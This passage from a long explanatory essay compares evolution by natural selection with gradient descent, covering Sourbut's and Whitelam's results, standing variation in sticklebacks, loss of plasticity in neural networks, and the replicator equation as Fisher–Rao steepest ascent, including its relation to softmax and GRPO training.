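6. Individuals don't exchange or mix genes.

The parent divides into a perfect clone and a mutant, and selection picks one of them to be the next parent. The mutant's chance of being picked depends only on how much fitter it is than the clone, and never falls as that difference grows. If selection picks the clone, the parent divides again, and this repeats until selection picks a mutant, which completes one step.

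Because mutations are tiny, fitness changes almost linearly around the parent. Every mutation is as likely to occur as its opposite. Mutations perpendicular to the gradient don't change fitness, so they are selected as often as their opposites and cancel on average. An uphill mutation is selected slightly more often than its downhill opposite, so the average step points up the gradient.

For example, suppose fitness rises by 2 per unit of the first number in the genome and by 1 per unit of the second, so the gradient is (2, 1). For simplicity, allow only four mutations: raising or lowering either number by 0.1. Let a mutant with a fitness difference of d win with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), a standard S-shaped curve that Sourbut suggests. Raising the first number then wins 55.0% of the time and lowering it wins 45.0%. For the second number, the figures are 52.5% and 47.5%. The average successful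 step is (0.0050, 0.0025), which points along the gradient. But each individual successful step is about 18 times as long as this average, and 46% of them lower fitness.

Sourbut extends the proof to larger populations in two ways. The first is to assume the single-walker regime, so that the parent and the mutant each stand for a whole population and the chance of winning becomes the chance of fixation. Sourbut grants that real natural selection doesn't satisfy this assumption, and Lenski's bacteria clearly violate it.

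The other way lets many mutations spread at once, provided that individuals mix their genes. Sourbut divides the genome into a part that everyone shares and mutations still "in flight", which have neither fixed nor died out. With enough mixing, every mutation is eventually combined with every genetic background, so beneficial mutations from different ancestors can end up in one genome. *Interference of Competing Beneficial Mutations on Recombining Chromosomes* analyses this process for pairs of mutations. If mutations are also small enough not to affect one another's value, each has an independent chance of fixation. The shared genome then changes by the sum of the mutations that fix, and that sum follows the gradient on average.

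This version requires that fitness not depend on what else is in the population, and that mixing be universal in the long run, which rules out separate species. It is closer to sexual organisms than the basic model is, but it doesn't cover Lenski's bacteria, which have no known way of exchanging genes.

### The same result for one network

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, had already proved a closely related result for neural networks. Their procedure keeps one network and adds a random number, with mean 0 and variance σ², to every parameter. If the loss doesn't rise, the network keeps the change. If the loss rises by Δ, the network keeps the change with probability e^(−βΔ), where a larger β means stricter selection. For small mutations, each parameter x then follows

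dx/dt = −(βσ²/2) · (slope of the loss with respect to x) + noise

where the noise is Gaussian (drawn from a bell curve) with variance σ² per step. This is gradient descent with learning rate βσ²/2 and added noise. Averaging over many independent runs removes the noise. If the procedure accepts no increase in loss at all, the formula changes. The gradient appears divided by its own length, so the average step is equally long on steep and gentle slopes.

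Whitelam and colleagues checked this on networks learning to reproduce a sine wave. They averaged each parameter of a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters over 100 independent runs, and got essentially the same network that gradient descent produced. With looser selection, individual runs in a smaller network looked little like gradient descent, although the average of 1,000 runs was still close. With large mutations, the results no longer matched gradient descent. The researchers say explicitly that the result requires no population.

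The claim about averages does not always hold, because the average slope across several runs equals the slope at their average position only while the runs stay close together or the slope changes at a constant rate. The loss (x² − 1)², for example, has two minima, at −1 and 1, with a hump between them. Gradient descent from x = 0.1 goes to 1, but noisy runs from the same point sometimes cross the hump and go to −1. If a quarter of them do, the average position is 0.5, which is not close to where gradient descent or any of the noisy runs ends. The loss there is 0.56, although every run has reached a loss near zero.

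In *Direct From Darwin*, the philosopher Daniel Grimmer instead objects that the acceptance rule comes from statistical physics, where β is an inverse temperature, and that no biologist should model chance in evolution as heat. This is a fair complaint about realism, but it doesn't affect the direction of the average step, because Sourbut's argument works for any rule under which fitter mutants win more often, including Kimura's formula.

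### Is it really the same as SGD?

The pseudonymous machine-learning writer nostalgebraist disputes that any of this makes selection equivalent to stochastic gradient descent (SGD). One objection is that the noise is different. SGD's noise comes from its mini-batches and is correlated across parameters. Suppose half the training examples have a gradient of (1, 2) and the other half have (−1, −2). The gradients cancel over the full set, but every mini-batch step moves the second parameter twice as far as the first, in the same direction. In Sourbut's model, random mutations would push the two parameters independently.

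Sourbut accepted the example and admitted not having shown that the noise is the same, but called this a minor detail. Sourbut argued that a more realistic model could have correlated noise if each round of selection took place in a randomly drawn environment, since each environment would act like a mini-batch.

The algorithms that Kucharavy and colleagues study support this. These algorithms test random changes to one network on a mini-batch and keep the best, without averaging the results. The researchers based them on the single-walker regime, so each change is judged separately. The researchers prove that the chosen change approaches the SGD step for that mini-batch, including its noise, as the changes get smaller and the number tested goes to infinity. The number tested must be very large because nearly all random directions in a large space are far from the gradient's direction. By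 the researchers' formula, in a network with only 100 parameters, about one random direction in 20 million lies within 60 degrees of the gradient.

nostalgebraist also objected that the size of the step in Sourbut's model depends on the steepness of the slope in a way that SGD's learning rate doesn't. Sourbut answered that practical training methods such as Adam, a popular variant of SGD, alter the step size too. nostalgebraist replied that people invent such variants precisely because the differences matter.

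This objection seems weaker than the one about noise. In the formula from Whitelam and colleagues, the learning rate βσ²/2 is constant as long as selection sometimes accepts a worse network. Similarly, in the single-walker regime, successful mutations are no larger on average on a steeper slope, but they occur more often in proportion to the steepness. The population's movement per generation is therefore proportional to the gradient, as in SGD. The learning rate varies only if it is measured per successful mutation instead of per generation.

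A more general objection, and a harder one to answer, is that any method that compares nearby points will follow the gradient on average when mutations have no preferred direction and are too small to detect curvature, because the gradient is then the only direction there is. nostalgebraist asked which optimizers, apart from those that calculate curvature, aren't equivalent to gradient descent by this standard, and doubted that the two processes share more than that they "do local optimization and involve randomness". Sourbut thought this went too far, since both processes also move systematically up the local slope.

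Sourbut's proof establishes the direction of the average step, which refutes the view that blind mutation has nothing to do with gradients. But calling evolution and SGD "equivalent" suggests that anything known about SGD carries over to evolution. The proof doesn't support that, because it covers only the average direction in the limit of tiny steps.

### Populations that split

Only one of nostalgebraist's objections is about the population itself. A population covers a region of the landscape, and in a high-dimensional space that region will soon include saddle points, where the ground rises in some directions and falls in others. nostalgebraist expects the population to split there into separate "tendrils", like dye spreading in water, so that it resembles several gradient descent paths rather than one.

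The fitness function x² − y² has a saddle at (0, 0). A single trajectory that starts exactly there has no slope to follow, but two variants at x = 0.01 and x = −0.01 have slopes that lead them in opposite directions. With a learning rate of 0.1, each gradient step multiplies x by 1.2, so after 25 steps the variants are at 0.95 and −0.95, about 95 times as far apart as when they started.

Universal mixing prevents such splits. When members of the two groups interbreed, many of their offspring land in the low-fitness region between them, and the population either stays together or loses one group. Sourbut acknowledged ruling out splits "by fiat", and thought them irrelevant to the analogy because speciation is one of the ways evolution differs from gradient descent. nostalgebraist concluded instead that we can learn little about a population of neural networks from a model that forbids splitting.

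Sourbut is right that an ordinary training run contains nothing like speciation. But speciation is one of the main ways a population might make a difference, so a proof that excludes it can't settle whether having a population matters. Whitelam and colleagues study one network. Sourbut's basic model has one parent and two offspring, and the extended versions allow more individuals only if they keep to one shared genome. These results are good evidence that climbing a smooth slope doesn't require a population, but given their assumptions, they can't show whether populations do anything else.

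Lenski's experiment suggests that the assumptions exclude many evolving populations. Coexisting lineages emerged even in populations that each began as a single cell and grew in well-mixed flasks where a little sugar was the only intended food, conditions Lenski had chosen partly to discourage coexistence. *Molecular Evolutionary Dynamics of Energy Limited Microorganisms* reports that new coexisting lineages took about 16,000 generations to emerge on average, so a study of a few thousand generations could easily have missed them.

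Grimmer's proof allows the population to split, and it covers asexual populations in which no member's fitness depends on the others. In each generation, selection multiplies each genotype's share by its fitness, and mutation then spreads the population slightly across nearby genotypes. Because members don't affect each other's fitness, one can divide the population into lineages, follow each separately, and add them up again without error. A lineage whose members are similar enough approximately follows noisy gradient ascent on the logarithm of fitness.

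To add the lineages back together, we weight each one in proportion to the product of its average fitness in every generation so far. If two lineages start with equal weight and one stays 1% fitter for 500 generations, it ends up with about 145 times the weight of the other. Grimmer illustrates the effect with a maze in which fitness is constant along the corridors, zero at the walls, and higher beyond the single exit. Almost every lineage would eventually wander out, but the population gets out as soon as its fastest lineage does, and that lineage's descendants then outgrow all those still inside. An ordinary training run corresponds to just one of these lineages.

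## What does existing variation let a population do that one model cannot?

Pennings (2007), in *Models of adaptation and speciation*, gives malaria as an example of how standing variation helps when conditions change. The parasite can become partly resistant to the drug pyrimethamine through a change of one DNA letter. If a few parasites already carry that change when doctors introduce the drug, their descendants can start to spread at once. Otherwise, resistance can't spread until a new mutation occurs.

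Breeders rely on existing variation. They can change most traits so quickly that new mutations have almost no time to contribute. Molecular geneticists, by contrast, long modelled adaptation as the spread of a single new mutation.

### How much a head start is worth

Pennings and Joachim Hermisson compared the two routes mathematically in 2005. A population with existing variation doesn't have to wait for a mutation, and it may already have several copies of the useful allele (a version of a gene). A single new copy with a 2% advantage has about a 4% chance of taking over, but if 50 copies are already present, the chance that at least one copy's line survives is 86%.

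Biologists call it a soft sweep when descendants of several copies spread together. In a hard sweep, everyone ends up with a descendant of one copy, along with the DNA that happened to lie next to it. A soft sweep preserves some of the differences in that neighbouring DNA, so the population loses less variation.

Existing variation helps small improvements the most. Suppose a population has 50,000 copies of a gene, and an allele that used to make no difference becomes useful. If the allele is a new mutation, cutting its advantage from 2% to 0.2% cuts its chance of spreading to the whole population from 4% to 0.4%. If it was already present, at whatever frequency it had reached by chance, the same cut lowers that chance only from about 70% to 49%.

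Often the allele was slightly harmful before the change. Let d be its earlier disadvantage, s its later advantage, u the mutation rate and N the number of gene copies in the population. The chance that the population adapts from copies it already has is then about

1 − (1 + R)^(−2Nu), where R = 2Ns/(2Nd + 1)

With N = 50,000, u = 10⁻⁶, d = 0.002 and s = 0.02, R is about 10 and the chance is 21%. New mutations alone would take 120 generations to give the same chance. In general, existing variation saves ln(1 + R)/s generations, which is always less than the time the allele needs to spread through the population. This saving is therefore fairly modest if only mutation replenishes the variation.

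Existing variation may give a population better alleles as well as faster adaptation. *Standing geographic variation in eclosion time* summarises Barrett and Schluter's (2008) argument that selection has probably already removed existing alleles with bad side effects, but has not yet acted on new mutations.

Biologists disagree about how often populations adapt from existing variation. *Soft Sweeps Are the Dominant Mode of Adaptation in the Human Genome* reports that most of its candidate sweeps look like soft sweeps from existing variation. *On the Unfounded Enthusiasm for Soft Selective Sweeps III* objects that "soft sweep" covers several processes that can leave similar traces, including selection on several new mutations. The evidence is stronger where researchers have found the useful allele in the ancestral population, as they have in sticklebacks.

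### The stickleback's armour

Marine threespine sticklebacks usually have 32 to 36 bony plates on each side. After the glaciers melted 10,000 to 20,000 years ago, some of these fish colonised lakes and streams, and many of the freshwater populations now have nine plates or fewer. Colosimo, Hosemann and colleagues (2005), in *Widespread Parallel Evolution in Sticklebacks by Repeated Fixation of Ectodysplasin Alleles*, traced most of the difference to one gene, *Eda*. To test this, they put a working mouse version of the gene into embryos of low-plated fish. Three of the 14 fish that took it up grew extra plates, and none of the 33 untreated siblings did.

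They then sequenced *Eda* in 15 low-plated populations from around the Northern Hemisphere. In all but one, from Japan, the alleles belonged to a single family that first appeared 2 to 10 million years ago, long before the lakes existed. Another 25 genes grouped the populations by geography, not by armour, so the fish had not all descended from one low-plated population that spread. They had lost their plates many times, nearly always through alleles from this old family.

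The allele was also present in the sea. Among fully armoured fish at the mouth of a Californian river, 8 of 109 carried one copy, and at a site in British Columbia 1 of 302 did. Fifty founders drawn at random from the Californian site would have a 98% chance of bringing at least one copy into a new lake, compared with 15% for fifty from the British Columbian site. Because the carriers had full armour, selection against low-plated fish in the sea would have had little effect on these copies.

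Barrett, Rogers and Schluter (2008), in *Natural Selection on a Major Armor Gene in Threespine Stickleback*, measured selection on the gene directly by putting marine fish in freshwater ponds. According to the UC Davis Fish Lab, fish with the low-plate allele grew faster and bred sooner, although the other allele seemed to do better for a time early in life. Rennison and colleagues (2015) caution that selection may be acting on another trait the gene affects. That would change why the fish lost their plates, but not where the allele came from.

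The wider claim about lakes is still debated. MacColl has suggested that the lake populations in one set of studies descend from two lineages that diverged before they reached the lakes. Roesti, Groh and colleagues argued in *Reply to MacColl* (March 2026) that much evidence contradicts this and favours repeated selection on old variation brought in by marine fish.

### Crossing a valley without moving the population

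Some improvements need two mutations, neither of which helps by itself. *Spatial Moran Models I* (Durrett and Moseley, 2015) gives the example of tumour suppressor genes. A cell with one working copy behaves normally, so the first mutation is neutral, and the cell's behaviour changes for the worse only when the second copy fails too. Biologists call this crossing a fitness plateau, or a fitness valley if the intermediate stage is harmful.

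In a small population, or the single-walker regime, the first mutation has to spread to the whole population before the second arrives. In a large population, a small group of carriers can produce the second mutation while almost all the others keep the original genotype. Weissman, Desai and colleagues (2009), in *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys*, credit Iwasa, Michor and Nowak (2004) with naming this process stochastic tunnelling.

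Suppose a population has a million members, each mutation has a one-in-a-million chance per individual per generation, and the first mutation is neutral. About one new carrier appears in each generation. Most carriers' lines die out quickly, but about one in T lasts for T generations and grows to roughly T members, which gives the second mutation about T² opportunities to occur. A line that reaches 1,000 members therefore provides about a million opportunities, enough to expect one double mutant. Since only about one line in 1,000 lasts that long, the wait for a successful line to begin is about 1,000 generations. Durrett and Moseley's formula, 1/(N·u₁·√u₂), gives the same figure, although this example is at the edge of the range where their theorem applies. If we include the time the line needs to grow, the average wait is closer to 1,500 generations.

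If the first mutation had to become fixed, the wait would be about a million generations, because one new carrier would still appear in each generation but would have only a one-in-a-million chance of taking over the population.

These figures are for the first double mutant, which may die out. If its advantage is 1%, only about one line in 10,000 produces a double mutant that survives, and the wait rises to between 10,000 and 20,000 generations. If the first mutation has a 1% disadvantage, its lines rarely outlast 100 generations and the wait is about a million generations. Fixation of such a mutation in a population this size, by contrast, is practically impossible, with a probability of around e^(−10,000).

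The population crosses the plateau in fewer generations than a lone searcher would, but it uses more trials. It produces about 1.5 billion individuals over 1,500 generations, while a lone searcher that had the same mutation rates and accepted every neutral change would need only two or three million trials. The test for "essential" ignores computing power, so by that test a population is incidental to crossing a plateau like this one.

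A fitness valley is harder for a single searcher to cross. A searcher that rejects every step that lowers fitness never crosses. One that accepts some of these steps, as in the procedure that Whitelam and colleagues studied, can cross, but it will also sometimes leave a good position without finding a better one. In a population, a few members can explore the valley while the rest stay at higher fitness. Ordinary gradient descent crosses neither plateaus nor valleys, because the slope is zero on a plateau and, on the near side of a valley, leads back toward higher fitness.

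### What one model can keep

Even a single organism carries some genetic variation. *Extensive standing genetic variation from a small number of founders* describes water fleas that researchers revived from three periods in one population's history: before, during and after heavy predation by fish. Twelve fleas from before the fish came held 94% of the variation found in all three samples. A flea has two copies of each chromosome, so it can carry two different versions of the same site. Individual fleas did so at 15% to 46% of the variable sites where selection seems to have acted.

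A network has one value for each weight, and training overwrites it. A checkpoint, which is a saved copy of all the weights at one moment, is the closest thing to those revived fleas. Checkpoints store alternatives, so if an old demand returns, a developer can load the model that met it. But all the checkpoints from one run lie on the same training path, so they include only states the model has already been in. Ordinary training also cannot take one useful part of a checkpoint and add it to the current model, whereas interbreeding can spread a single *Eda* allele through a population.

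Replay keeps old data and mixes them with new data. It stores old demands instead of old solutions, so the model can maintain or relearn what those demands required. It helps less with demands the stored data don't cover.

Neither method guarantees that a model can keep learning. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained an 18-layer network to recognise five classes of picture, then ten, and so on up to 100. At each stage they trained it on all the classes so far, starting from the best checkpoint of the previous stage. At first this worked better than training a new network on the same classes. After 40 classes it began to do worse, and with all 100 its accuracy was 5% lower than the new network's. The researchers call this decline loss of plasticity. It differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities.

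Large networks also have many directions in which to move, so a model can sometimes go around a barrier in the loss instead of over it. The earlier loss (x² − 1)² has a hump between its minima at −1 and 1. If we add a second parameter, so that the loss becomes (x² + y² − 1)², a circle of zero loss joins the two minima. A model can now move from one to the other while its loss stays at zero, but the gradient is zero along the circle, so something else has to move it. This gives a single trajectory some of the freedom that tunnelling gives a population. However, it doesn't store alternatives, because the model is at only one point on the circle, and a new task may change the circle.

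The noise from mini-batches can supply that movement, much as mutation does, but it leaves no record of the positions tried. It also disappears where a network may need it most. A ReLU, a common kind of unit, outputs zero whenever the weighted sum of its inputs is negative. If that happens on every training example, the unit is called dead. The gradient for its incoming weights is then zero on every example, so the noise in that gradient is zero too.

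A dead unit is unused capacity that is hard to recover. Spare units that still respond are more useful because they can learn something new, but they have not yet learned a solution, whereas the marine sticklebacks already had the allele that selection would favour in the lakes.

### Networks that stop learning

Dohare and colleagues measured the loss of plasticity on a long series of equally difficult tasks built from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each task was to tell two classes apart, such as cats and houses. The network trained on 1,200 images for 250 passes and was tested on 200 others before moving on to a new pair of classes. With ordinary backpropagation, it classified up to 88% of the test images correctly on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, it did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which has no hidden units. The researchers repeated each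 setting 30 times and found the same pattern at every learning rate.

Performance can get worse even when the task stays the same. They also used reinforcement learning to teach a simulated ant to walk, with friction held constant. The ant improved for about 3 million time steps and then got worse, and after 20 million it failed in every episode. The training data still changed, because they depended on how the ant behaved.

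During the decline on a series of 800 scrambled versions of a handwritten-digit task, up to 25% of units died, the weights kept growing, and the remaining units became more redundant. With Adam, about 60% of units died. These three changes don't fully explain the decline, because dropout, which switches off units at random during training, made it worse without noticeably worsening any of them.

Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, adds one operation to normal training. The algorithm scores each hidden unit by a running average of the size of its output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights. Periodically, it resets the lowest-scoring unit in a layer, giving it new random incoming weights and setting its outgoing weights to zero. The zero weights keep the new unit from immediately affecting the network's output, but they also give it the lowest possible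 score, so the algorithm protects it from replacement for a set number of updates. In the 100-class experiment, the algorithm replaced one unit about every 200 updates in a layer of 512.

This was enough to eliminate the loss of plasticity in that experiment. It also gave the best results on the ImageNet series, where the network kept its ability to learn over 5,000 tasks.

The researchers describe the method as a form of variation and selection among units. It removes units selectively, but it doesn't copy the best ones, and it draws each replacement's weights from the same random distribution as the original weights. In biological terms, it restores the supply of mutations but doesn't build up a stock of alternatives that have already proved harmless or useful somewhere else.

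Later work has found the same decline in more kinds of network. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) reports that in four architectures, including a vision transformer, dead or duplicate units became more common as accuracy fell. *Restoring Neural Network Plasticity for Faster Transfer Learning* (2026) argues that a similar loss can occur when developers adapt a trained model to a new kind of data. It is less clear how far this applies to large language models. Dohare and colleagues considered a systematic study of them too expensive, and noted that plasticity loss may not appear over a small number of tasks.

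The speed of change also matters. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) notes that most experiments switch tasks abruptly, and finds that loss of plasticity is less of a problem when tasks blend into one another. But gradual change doesn't always prevent it. Dohare and colleagues had already tested a problem in which one input bit flipped at a time, and performance declined with all six types of unit they tried. Their network had only five hidden units, so the result is weak evidence about large networks.

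The most important dispute for the comparison with evolution is whether sustained learning needs randomness. Dohare and colleagues concluded that it needs a random component that gradients can't provide. But in their ImageNet series, a penalty on large weights, which adds no randomness, also preserved plasticity for at least 5,000 tasks. On the digit tasks, the penalty alone only slowed the loss of plasticity, while combining it with random noise added to the weights almost stopped the loss.

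*Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) adds further evidence that randomness may not be needed. It proposes a different penalty, which keeps each layer from stretching or squashing its inputs too unevenly, and shows how this can revive dead units. A penalty on the weights can do this because it can have a slope even where the error on the data has none. The method preserved plasticity in both supervised and reinforcement learning. *AltNet* (2025) describes the precise cause of plasticity loss as unknown, but these results suggest that a single model can keep learning without a constant supply of random variants.

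## Is selection among a fixed set of variants also a gradient method?

When marine sticklebacks reached the lakes, some probably already carried the low-plate allele, so selection there only had to raise its share. The simplest model of this process has a fixed list of variants and no mutation. Let x_i be the share of variant i, f_i its fitness (here a growth rate per member) and f̄ the population's average fitness. Then

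dx_i/dt = x_i(f_i − f̄)

This is the replicator equation, and it follows from exponential growth. A variant's numbers grow at the rate f_i and the whole population grows at the rate f̄, so the variant's share grows at the rate f_i − f̄.

Suppose three variants have shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and fitnesses of 1, 2 and 3. The average fitness is 1.7, so the shares change at rates of −0.35, 0.09 and 0.26. Multiplying each rate by the variant's fitness and adding the results shows that average fitness rises at a rate of 0.61. This equals the variance in fitness, 0.5 × 0.49 + 0.3 × 0.09 + 0.2 × 1.69, which is the covariance rule for selection again, with fitness as the trait. After one unit of time the shares are about 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. The middle variant's share grows until the average fitness reaches 2, then shrinks.

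Selection among a fixed set of variants climbs a smoother landscape than a search that changes one variant into another. In the word puzzle, suppose HEAD has fitness 1, TAIL has fitness 2 and every string between them has fitness 0. A search that changes one letter at a time has to cross a valley to get from HEAD to TAIL. In a population that contains only the two words, average fitness is 1 plus TAIL's share, so it rises linearly as that share grows. As long as each variant's fitness is constant, average fitness has no valleys or lesser peaks as a function of the shares, however rugged the landscape of words is.

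### Measuring the length of a step

The replicator equation always goes up this ramp, but whether it takes the steepest route depends on how we measure distance. With ordinary distance, steepest ascent in the three-variant example changes the shares in the proportions −1, 0 and 1. The worst variant's share falls, the best one's rises by the same amount and the middle one's stays the same, whatever the current shares are, whereas under selection the changes depend on the current shares.

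*A new mathematical framework for the study of linkage and selection* (Shahshahani, 1979) brought a different measure of distance into mathematical biology. The squared length of a step is the sum of (change in x_i)²/x_i, so the same change in share adds more when the variant is rare. A change of 0.01 adds 0.0002 to the squared length if the share is 0.5, and 0.01 if the share is 0.01.

The steepest direction is the set of changes v_i that add up to zero and maximize Σf_i v_i − ½Σv_i²/x_i, the gain in average fitness minus half the squared length. At the maximum, f_i − v_i/x_i is the same constant c for every variant, so v_i = x_i(f_i − c). The changes add up to zero only if c is the average fitness f̄, which gives the replicator equation, v_i = x_i(f_i − f̄).

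In the example, moving in selection's direction raises average fitness by 0.781 per unit of Shahshahani's distance, while moving in the direction (−1, 0, 1) raises it by 0.756. The order reverses per unit of ordinary distance, where selection's direction gains 1.370 and the other gains 1.414.

Statisticians had arrived at Shahshahani's measure for other reasons. This matters because almost any process that steadily raises some quantity is steepest ascent under a measure built for the purpose, so the result would mean little if Shahshahani's had been built that way. Statisticians call it the Fisher–Rao metric (or Fisher information metric), and it describes how easily one can tell two nearby probability distributions apart from samples. It averages the squared rate at which the logarithm of each probability changes. For outcome i that rate is 1/x_i, and the outcome occurs with probability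 x_i, so it contributes x_i · (1/x_i)², or 1/x_i, to the average. *Information Geometry and Evolutionary Game Theory* (Harper, 2009) uses this calculation to show that the two measures are identical on a finite set.

Up to a constant factor, Fisher–Rao is also the only such metric that ignores distinctions carrying no information. Suppose a variant's share rises from 0.20 to 0.22, which adds 0.02²/0.20 = 0.002 to the squared length. If a neutral marker divides the variant into two halves, each rises from 0.10 to 0.11 and adds 0.001, so the total is still 0.002. The variant's contribution to the ordinary squared distance would fall by half, even though selection has not changed.

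The same mathematics describes Bayesian updating, so it isn't specific to biology. A hypothesis's new probability is its old probability multiplied by how well it predicted the data, divided by the average across hypotheses. Selection changes variants' shares from one generation to the next in the same way, with fitness in place of predictive success. *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009) attributes the similarity to a shared geometry and concludes that results such as the variance rule are mathematical facts that happen to describe evolution.

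### Variants that are missing at the start

Because x_i multiplies the whole right-hand side of the equation, a variant that starts with zero share never appears. A fourth variant with a fitness of 100 would not change the example if no member of the population had it. Harper calls the equation "non-innovative" for this reason.

A small starting share, by contrast, only delays a variant's rise. A variant that starts at one millionth of the population, with a growth rate 1 per unit of time higher than its rivals', matches their combined share after about 14 units. Real populations can also lose a rare variant by chance, but the replicator equation leaves this out because it assumes an infinite population.

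### Fitness that depends on the others

So far each variant's fitness has been constant. Baez (2021), in *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, proves that when fitness is frequency-dependent, the squared speed at which the population changes, measured by Fisher–Rao distance, still equals the variance in fitness. But average fitness no longer has to rise.

For example, suppose members of a population meet in random pairs. Two cooperators earn 3 each and two defectors earn 1 each, but when a cooperator meets a defector, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. Defectors always do better than cooperators, so they take over, and average fitness falls from 3 to 1. Selection still climbs a gradient, but it is the gradient of 2d − d²/2, where d is the defectors' share, rather than the gradient of average fitness.

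With only two variants, such a function always exists. For three or more, *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) gives the exact condition. When fitness comes from meetings in pairs, the condition applies to any three variants arranged in a circle: the fitness each gains from meeting the next must add up to the same total clockwise and anticlockwise. Symmetric interactions, in which both partners always gain the same amount, satisfy this condition, and the function selection climbs is then half the average fitness.

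Rock–paper–scissors fails the test. If a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, the payoffs around the cycle total 3 in one direction and −3 in the other. Suppose half the population plays rock and a quarter plays each of the others. Rock then averages 0, paper 0.25 and scissors −0.25, so paper spreads and scissors declines. Once paper is common, rock declines because it loses to paper, scissors recovers because it beats paper, and eventually rock increases again.

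Average fitness is always zero, because each variant's gain is another's equal loss. The product of the three shares stays at its starting value of 0.03125, and the population follows a closed loop back to its starting point. Steepest ascent can't do this, because the function it climbs would need a higher value at that same point on return than at the start.

Hofbauer and Sigmund also describe games in which wins and losses differ in size. If a win adds more to a strategy's payoff than a loss subtracts, the population spirals in towards a stable mixture. If a loss subtracts more, the population spirals outwards, and each strategy in turn makes up nearly all of it.

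### Ordinary gradient descent that multiplies

A single trajectory can reproduce selection among fixed variants if its parameters take the right form. Let a loss L depend on weights w_i, and store each weight as the square of a parameter, w_i = u_i². Ordinary gradient descent on u, in very small steps, gives du_i/dt = −2u_i ∂L/∂w_i by the chain rule. Since w_i changes 2u_i times as fast as u_i,

dw_i/dt = −4w_i ∂L/∂w_i

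Each weight therefore grows or shrinks in proportion to its own size, as a variant's numbers do, and −4∂L/∂w_i corresponds to fitness. The weights need not add up to 1, but each weight's share of the total follows the replicator equation. If L = −(w₁ + 2w₂ + 3w₃) and the weights start at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the shares initially change at rates of −1.4, 0.36 and 1.04, four times the rates in the three-variant example.

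The squares work because steepest descent on the square roots of the shares is also steepest descent on the shares under the Fisher–Rao metric. The shares add up to 1, so their square roots are the coordinates of a point on a sphere, and distance along that sphere is half the Fisher–Rao distance between the shares.

Machine learning researchers call this kind of growth exponentiated gradient, which multiplies each weight by e^(−η·slope) at every step, where η is the learning rate. It is a case of mirror descent, a family of methods that transform the weights, take a gradient step on the transformed values and transform back. Exponentiated gradient uses the logarithm as its transformation, while ordinary gradient descent uses none. *Reparameterizing Mirror Descent as Gradient Descent* (Amid and Warmuth, 2020) proves that, in continuous time, gradient descent on u with w = u²/4 follows the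 same path as exponentiated gradient. Dividing by 4 here removes the factor of 4. The paper notes that the result was already known and cites a 1979 book on the geometry of population genetics.

*Linear programming using diagonal linear networks* (2023) points out that the two methods differ when steps have finite size. For a slope of −3 and a learning rate of 0.1, exponentiated gradient multiplies the weight by 1.35 and gradient descent on u multiplies it by 1.32. At a learning rate of 1, the factors are 20.1 and 6.25. Amid and Warmuth report that the two methods still stay close in many important cases.

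Storing weights as squares also changes which solution training finds. Suppose a model must satisfy w₁ + 2w₂ = 2, with squared error as the loss. Gradient descent on the weights directly, starting from zero, ends at (0.4, 0.8). With w = u² and both weights starting at one millionth, w₂ grows twice as fast in relative terms, and training ends near (0.001, 0.9995). The weights compete because the error that drives both disappears once w₁ + 2w₂ reaches 2, and by then w₂ has supplied nearly all of that sum. Amid and Warmuth prove a general version for linear problems with many exact solutions. From a tiny, equal start, the multiplicative rule tends to the solution whose weights have the smallest total size, if it reaches an exact solution.

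In this example each weight's fitness depends on the other weight, so one parameter vector can represent some frequency dependence. But weights that share one loss can't cycle endlessly, as strategies can in rock–paper–scissors. Their interactions are symmetric, because the effect of w_j on the slope for w_i and the effect of w_i on the slope for w_j are the same second derivative of L, and the loss falls along the whole path. Endless cycling requires more than one loss, as when models train against each other.

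### Probabilities in a language model

Language models usually store probabilities as a softmax, in which each probability w_i is proportional to e^(s_i) and training adjusts the scores s_i. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model that chooses among fixed policies (ways of responding) in this way. Plain gradient ascent on the average reward changes each score at the rate w_i(r_i − r̄), where r_i is the policy's reward and r̄ is the average. The replicator equation would require a rate of r_i − r̄. The extra factor of w_i makes the scores of rare policies change more slowly.

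The table shows how gradient ascent on average fitness changes the shares in the three-variant example, depending on which parameters it adjusts.

| Parameters | Variant 1 | Variant 2 | Variant 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shares themselves | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| u, with w = u²/4 and a fixed total | −0.35 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Softmax scores | −0.127 | 0.056 | 0.071 |

Only the second row matches selection. But Barzdukas and colleagues show that the softmax version also matches if training uses the natural gradient, which corrects each step for Fisher–Rao distance.

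The difference matters most when several variants are equally good. Suppose a model gives one correct answer with probability 0.3, another correct answer with probability 0.1 and a wrong answer with probability 0.6. Under the replicator equation, the two correct answers keep their ratio of 3 to 1, so they end at 0.75 and 0.25. Under plain softmax training, the ratio keeps rising. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the same effect for GRPO, where the correct answer that is most common at the start eventually takes over completely.

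They compare GRPO to natural selection, but by their own equations plain GRPO removes more variety than selection would. If each update includes a penalty for moving away from the current probabilities, GRPO becomes the replicator equation for small steps. The loss of variety fits the earlier finding that reinforcement learning can reduce the number of problems a model solves given many tries.

Rad and colleagues also find a counterpart to genetic drift, the random change in shares that occurs in a finite population. GRPO estimates rewards from a small group of sampled answers, and the error in this estimate has the same mathematical form as drift. Its typical size shrinks as one over the square root of the group size. As in the replicator equation, a type of answer with zero probability never appears. In a real model, hardly any answer has a probability of exactly zero, but an answer too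 rare to be sampled also gets no reward.

The theory was tested by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python, using rewards from an unreliable checker. As predicted, accuracy rose when the checker passed correct programs more often than wrong ones, and fell when it passed wrong programs more often. This is weak evidence for the comparison with selection, since any method that learns from rewards should get worse when the rewards favour mistakes.

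### Several policies in one set of weights

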